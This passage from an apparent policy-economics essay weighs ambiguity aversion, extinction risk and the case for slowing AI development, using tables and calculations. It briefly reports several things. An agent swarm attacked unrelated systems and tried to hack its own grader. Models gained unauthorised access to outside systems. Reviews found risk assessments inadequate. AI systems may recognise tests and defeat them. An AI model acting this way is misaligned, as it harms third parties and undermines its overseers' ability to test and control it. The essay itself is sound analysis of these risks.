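| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Implied value of a year of life | Highest acceptable chance if that value is 6 |
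|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Higher risk aversion still makes the planner more cautious, but the limits on acceptable risk are no longer near zero. A planner with the more ordinary value of life would reject the level of risk that the most worried experts estimate but accept the levels that many others estimate.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to make a takeover safe. With risk aversion of 1, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption in every future year. This result is more robust, falling only to 80% if a year of life is worth six years of consumption. But people in this model expect 30% annual growth, so they would be giving up most of a fast-growing income. The figure therefore does not show how much to spend on safety research today.

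They add that people would pay at least 10% of consumption even at LeCun's very low estimate. But that calculation assumes a takeover has already happened and uses a 1% chance for each of the last two steps, so the combined risk is about 2%. This is roughly 200 times the estimate they attribute to LeCun.

### What ambiguity aversion could add

Hardly any model of AI catastrophe includes ambiguity aversion or robust control. Lashkari suggests replacing expected utility in Jones's model with the maxmin rule, applied to a set of plausible probabilities of existential catastrophe. Lashkari doesn't solve this version in the slides, and no one appears to have published a solution in 2025 or 2026.

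Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest to an ambiguity-based model of AI catastrophe. Their regulator wants a rule for a new technology that works well whatever the developer may privately learn about its dangers. The best rule is a fixed tax combined with a hard limit on development. Below the limit, extra research doesn't raise the developer's tax, so bad news can still persuade it to stop. The limit protects against a developer that sees no disaster and grows steadily more optimistic, though never optimistic enough to satisfy the regulator. If the regulator learns too, the limit changes with its beliefs. But the regulator and the developer start with the same probability that the technology is harmful. The ambiguity is about what the developer will learn, so the model doesn't include disagreement among experts about catastrophe.

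Other recent models omit ambiguity aversion. *GATE* (2025), an integrated assessment model of AI automation, lets users make the planner uncertain about how fast computing power will automate work. This uncertainty can lead the planner to invest more cautiously in AI, but it concerns economic returns, not catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that competing firms in large enough markets race to build artificial general intelligence even when the expected value of reaching it is negative.

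A simple version of Lashkari's proposal can be solved by hand. It starts from Jones's baseline, includes the cost of all ten years of spending, and gives the planner two equally weighted models. The initial risk is 100 times higher in one model than in the other, similar to the gap between the forecasters' quartiles.

| Average risk | Risk in the worse model | Spending under expected utility | Spending under maxmin |
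|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 3.96% | 0% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 8.3% | 15.7% |
| 10% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 23% |

Ambiguity aversion matters most when the average risk is just too low to justify any spending. At 2%, it changes the answer from nothing to 5.7% of GDP a year. At 10%, expected utility already supports a huge programme, and infinite ambiguity aversion adds less than half as much again. A planner with a finite aversion and an exponential φ would choose an amount between the last two columns. (By the upper bound explained earlier, ambiguity aversion can at most double the benefit of safety spending here.)

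The effect reverses if the planner doubts whether safety spending works. Suppose the initial risk is 5% in both models, but spending can remove 10% of it in one and 90% in the other. An expected-utility planner still spends 8.3% of GDP. A maxmin planner spends nothing, because the worse model is now the one in which spending does little to reduce the risk.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that perceiving a large risk of extinction can make people more impatient and weaken their motive to invest in avoiding it. Ambiguity aversion could have a similar effect if it makes a planner more pessimistic about dangers that the safety spending cannot reduce.

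Ambiguity aversion can matter most in the decision whether to develop transformative AI at all. Suppose the planner who accepts up to a 16% chance of immediate extinction has two models. One has a 90% weight and gives a 1% chance of extinction, while the other has a 10% weight and gives a 95% chance. The average is 10.4%, so an expected-utility planner goes ahead. A maxmin planner refuses, and would still refuse if the pessimistic model had a weight of one in a million. Because the most pessimistic model alone can determine a yes-or-no decision like this, a government using the maxmin rule would first have to decide whose estimates to include.

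## Differences between climate and AI that change the result

The planner in the climate models governs the whole world, knows roughly what abatement costs, and can rely on abatement to reduce damage. A government setting AI policy has none of these advantages. Some of these differences strengthen the argument for precaution, while others weaken or reverse it.

Suppose a government can slow AI development or let it go ahead, and gives equal weight to two models. In the "dangerous" model, slowing cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%. In the "safe" model, the chance is zero either way. A catastrophe would reduce utility by D, and slowing reduces it by c in either model.

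| | Go ahead | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | −0.2D | −0.1D − c |
| Safe model | 0 | −c |

On average, going ahead is worth −0.1D and slowing is worth −0.05D − c, so an expected-utility planner slows AI if c is below 0.05D. A maxmin planner considers only the dangerous model and slows AI if c is below 0.1D. Ambiguity aversion can therefore double the largest c a planner will accept, but this depends on the structure of the example.

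### Estimates without a shared model

The twenty estimates of climate sensitivity differ, but they are based on the same physics and overlapping data, which ruled out some answers, such as a sensitivity near zero. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing comparable limits estimates of extinction from AI.

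They see only three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the observed frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. That leaves personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The middle half of the "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, ranged from almost zero to 1%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

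Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show whom to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better. But they assume that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event less likely than 1%. So track records can in principle reveal exaggeration of rare risks, although skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

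Ambiguity-averse rules are meant for cases where probabilities are unreliable, so the unreliability of AI risk estimates doesn't by itself count against precaution. Physics helps exclude extreme estimates for climate but not for AI, so ambiguity aversion could matter more for AI. Its effect is also harder to estimate there, because a few outliers with little support could determine the policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to work on it or to take up forecasting. If so, a government that gave extra weight to the highest estimates would be adding caution to figures that already overstate the danger.

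Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and argue that restricting AI development would probably raise the risk of extinction. One reader commented beneath the essay that someone who distrusts all the forecasts has little basis for confidence that restrictions would backfire, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. The reader has a point. In the example, slowing AI does no good in the safe model, so it fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test at any cost above zero. Their test rejects such a policy however much it helps in the other models, much as maxmin judges policies only by the most pessimistic model.

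Their political argument for treating the two errors differently is better. They hold that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This claim is about legitimacy, so a government could accept it without believing that the risk is low.

### Whether slowing AI reduces disagreement

Ambiguity aversion raises abatement most reliably when abatement brings the models' forecasts closer together. Berger and colleagues could check this for the Atlantic circulation because the interviewers had asked each scientist about several levels of warming. The AI estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss are single numbers that are not conditional on any policy, so they measure how much experts disagree but not how that disagreement would change if governments acted.

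Another reader of the essay doubted that anyone could fill this gap. Climate economists can describe a world without climate policy, since companies have little reason to cut emissions on their own. But AI companies already want systems that do what their users ask, so there is no clear baseline without safety work. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless for policy. This goes too far, because a government can use each expert's estimates under two specified policies, such as the present rules and a particular treaty, without needing a baseline that excludes all safety work. Researchers could collect those estimates in a survey.

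The answers would probably depend on how drastic the policy was. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that careful development could make the risks very small, and he argues in the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce them. People who think alignment is nearly impossible would expect much less from the extra time, but they would agree that AI cannot cause a catastrophe if nobody builds it.

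Suppose that an optimist and a pessimist, with equal weights, give these chances of catastrophe:

| Policy | Optimist | Pessimist | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further precaution | 10% | 90% | 40 points |
| Slower development | 2% | 85% | 41.5 points |
| A stop that everyone obeys | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Slower development lowers the chance by 6.5 percentage points on average but by only 5 according to the pessimist, so extreme ambiguity aversion makes slower development about a quarter less valuable. The stop lowers the chance by 50 points on average and by 90 according to the pessimist, so extreme ambiguity aversion makes the stop 80% more valuable. This difference can therefore reverse the climate result for moderate measures, but it strengthens the result for drastic measures that are certain to work.

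### Benefits that are ambiguous too

Ambiguity about the cost of abatement makes the climate planner more reluctant to abate. We might expect the same for AI, where the main drawback of slowing is losing benefits that nobody can measure yet. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

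The effect usually goes the other way. A government that abates takes on the ambiguous cost, but one that slows AI gives up an ambiguous gain, which an ambiguity-averse planner values less. The table uses the same dangerous and safe models as before and varies only the cost of slowing. "Uncertain" means that this cost is either zero or twice the average, with equal weight.

| Cost of slowing AI | Expected utility: slow if average cost is below | Maxmin: slow if average cost is below |
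|---|---|---|
| A known amount | 0.05D | 0.1D |
| An uncertain expense | 0.05D | 0.05D |
| An uncertain lost benefit, unrelated to the danger | 0.05D | no limit |
| An uncertain lost benefit, large only if AI is dangerous | 0.05D | 0.05D |

The third row counts against maxmin as much as it supports slowing down, since the planner would forgo a benefit of any size if it were zero in one model. The last row may be closer to the truth. An AI system capable enough to cure diseases is probably also capable enough to be dangerous, so the benefits would be largest in the model with the greatest danger and would partly offset it. Ambiguity aversion then has no effect in this example.

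AI could also reduce other dangers. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh describes a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which technology creates risks but also supplies the means of protection. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 2% in one model and 20% in another, and AI would halve it. The benefit is then 1 percentage point in the first model and 10 in the second, and an ambiguity-averse planner gives more weight to the second model. In that case, AI development works as insurance, and ambiguity aversion is a reason to continue it.

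### Extinction as a single loss

Leigh represents what is special about extinction by adding a survival term to the usual formula for welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt,

where c_t is consumption, ρ is the discount rate and S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession or a war lowers consumption for a time. Extinction switches S_t to zero permanently, so nobody is left to rebuild.

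In the studies of climate sensitivity, the size of the ambiguity premium depended on the damage curve. An analysis of extinction from AI doesn't need one, because people who disagree about that risk mostly agree on what extinction would mean and differ over how likely it is. A planner also can't reduce the harm after extinction, whereas Lemoine and Traeger's planner can cut emissions after the climate passes a tipping point. Both differences strengthen the case for precaution.

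A judgement about the value of the future replaces the damage curve. Leigh contrasts views that extinction is bad only for people alive at the time with views that also count the people who would have lived later. Discounting matters just as much. Leigh notes that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now.

Counting future generations makes the loss larger, which also leads an ambiguity-averse planner to give more weight to the pessimistic models. As in the earlier examples, though, most of the extra caution would come from the larger loss itself.

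Leigh argues that when a loss is final, uncertainty is a reason to put more weight on prevention, because nobody can learn from the failure and try again. But a final loss would deserve extra weight even if everyone agreed on its probability, so this argument doesn't specifically support ambiguity aversion. Leigh also warns that official estimates of extinction risk may be too low, while Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who becomes a forecaster suggests that expert estimates may be too high.

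Not every AI disaster would be final. Amodei worries about a swarm of AI agents taking over much of the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Governments could recover from that and learn from it, if smaller disasters come before larger ones.

### Whether warnings come in time

The planner in Jensen and Traeger's model reads the temperature every year and adjusts the carbon tax, which helps explain their small premium. Yearly adjustment is plausible for warming because warming is slow. Leigh observes that late action can still save lives in many environmental crises and some pandemics, but is much less likely to when a threat arrives abruptly.

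AI has already produced some warnings. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the system that graded its work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the internet.

Developers don't always notice such events quickly. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems on four occasions. The test environments were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out some transcripts. It is reassuring that a broader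 search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Still, the seven-month delay is about as long as Amodei's estimate of the time left before such a swarm becomes really dangerous.

METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered later models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's summary on the blog ai.rud.is, that report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and the best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to be informative.

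In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, an assurance that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

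A short calculation shows why the quality of the tests matters. Suppose that a planner gives the dangerous and safe models equal weight, and that a test would reveal the danger, if there is any, with probability q. After a clean result, the weight on the dangerous model is

(1 − q) / (2 − q).

The weight falls from 50% to 9% if q is 90%, but only to 41% if q is 30%. Repeating a weak test helps little if the same flaw defeats it every time, for instance because the AI system recognises the test. Anthropic lists such awareness among the limitations of its risk assessment. An ambiguity-averse planner who doesn't know q would also give more weight to low values of q.

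Temperature records are public, while much of the evidence about AI belongs to the companies that build it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A government relying on the published version would know less than METR, which was itself unsure.

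All this strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is clear. In the climate studies, the premiums were largest where policy didn't respond to bad news, and a government that gets bad news late is in much the same position.

### Whether a pause can be reversed

A climate planner can loosen a carbon tax next year but can't easily remove the carbon dioxide already emitted. AI looks similar at first, because a government can lift a pause but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

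The option to end a slowdown early lowers its expected cost. Suppose that halfway through a slowdown, the government in the original example finds out which model is right and ends the slowdown if AI is safe. The cost is then c in the dangerous model and c/2 in the safe one. An expected-utility planner now accepts a c of up to 0.067D instead of 0.05D. The maxmin planner's limit stays at 0.1D, because in the dangerous model the slowdown continues. Reversibility therefore strengthens the case for slowing but reduces how much ambiguity aversion adds to it.

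But restarting may not bring back the same situation. Companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause on training, then make a large jump when it ended. Such a jump would be worrying if dangerous capabilities can appear suddenly as models grow, which is another limitation in Anthropic's list. A country that paused might also permanently lose its lead.

The timing of a pause matters too. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying those early systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he considers today's models far more informative. If countries will tolerate only one long pause, using it too early could leave them worse off than waiting, a problem that a carbon tax doesn't have.

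Waiting also carries a risk, because a promise to stop later may not hold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Even if he is right, a government can't count on companies to stop voluntarily when the warnings come.

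### Rivals who do not pause

If one country burns less coal, other countries may burn a little more, which offsets part of the cut, but total emissions normally still fall. With AI, one developer's caution could increase the danger by letting a less careful one take the lead. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop AI development altogether, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

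A third model, called "rival", can represent this concern. In it, slowing AI raises from 10% to 20% the chance of another catastrophe, which also causes a loss of D.

| | Go ahead | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | −0.2D | −0.1D − c |
| Safe model | 0 | −c |
| Rival model | −0.1D | −0.2D − c |

The worst outcome is now −0.2D from going ahead and −0.2D − c from slowing, so a maxmin planner goes ahead whenever c is above zero. With equal weights, an expected-utility planner does too, because slowing prevents as many catastrophes as it causes.

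The rules differ if the planner considers the rival model unlikely. The next table shows the highest cost at which the planner would still slow AI, with a weight of 10% on the rival model and 45% on each of the other two. The values are calculated using the smooth ambiguity model with an exponential φ.

| Aversion coefficient × D | Dangerous and safe models only | With a 10% weight on the rival model |
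|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 0.050D | 0.035D |
| 10 | 0.081D | 0.052D |
| 50 | 0.100D | 0.030D |
| Infinite (maxmin) | 0.100D | 0 |

Moderate ambiguity aversion makes the planner more willing to slow AI, because the dangerous model still has most of the weight among the bad outcomes. If the aversion becomes very strong, the planner becomes less willing, and eventually unwilling to slow AI at all. So greater ambiguity aversion does not always strengthen the case for slowing AI, even for a planner whose beliefs favour slowing.

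The maxmin result also depends on a difference of one percentage point, which nobody could estimate. If slowing raised the other catastrophe's chance from 9% to 19%, the harm from slowing in the rival model would still be 10 points, but a maxmin planner would again slow AI at a cost of up to 0.01D.

Every developer can also use the rival model as an excuse. Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, notes that AI companies' leaders acknowledge a sizeable chance of disaster but carry on because they believe they can race more safely than their competitors. Soares doesn't claim to know whether they are right, but says that anyone who takes on such a responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances. The table treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, but Soares wants companies and governments to change it.

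If an agreement kept the chance of catastrophe in the rival model at 10%, the worst outcome of slowing would be −0.1D − c. The maxmin limit would return to 0.1D.

### The case that the analogy holds

Defenders of the analogy can say that only the last comparison is fair. The climate models calculate a carbon tax for the whole world, not for one country acting alone, so the AI counterpart is a joint slowdown, not a pause by one company. Leigh stresses that countries have reason to leave prevention to others in both cases, but economists don't usually treat this as an objection to the optimal carbon tax.

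Those who favor early limits on AI can also argue that climate and AI differ less than they seem to. Physics limits the estimates of warming, but the largest ambiguity effects came from damages at 5 or 6 °C, where economists have no data. Climate economists were therefore guessing about the part of the problem that matters most, as AI forecasters are now. A joint limit on the most dangerous AI systems would also reduce the risk in nearly every model in which a risk exists, and abatement is attractive for the same reason. A government that can't rely on timely warnings also has more reason to act early than Jensen and Traeger's well-informed planner.

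Even some people with a commercial interest in speed now favour slowing. Amodei proposes limits on the pace of development, first among companies in democratic countries and then through talks with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf also notes that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors at the time, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Binding rules for every company would address that concern better than voluntary restraint.

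This is a good case for a particular kind of policy, and it depends heavily on compliance. Suppose that rivals would secretly break the agreement with probability x, and that cheating cancels its benefits. The chance of catastrophe under the agreement is then 10% plus x times 10 percentage points in both the dangerous and the rival model. A maxmin planner accepts a cost of up to

0.1(1 − x)D.

At a 50% chance of cheating, the limit is 0.05D, no higher than the expected-utility limit in the original example. If cheating is certain under any model on the planner's list, the limit is zero. Amodei's plan accordingly begins with verification. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would work inside each company and check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but checking compliance in countries that don't want inspectors would be much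 harder.
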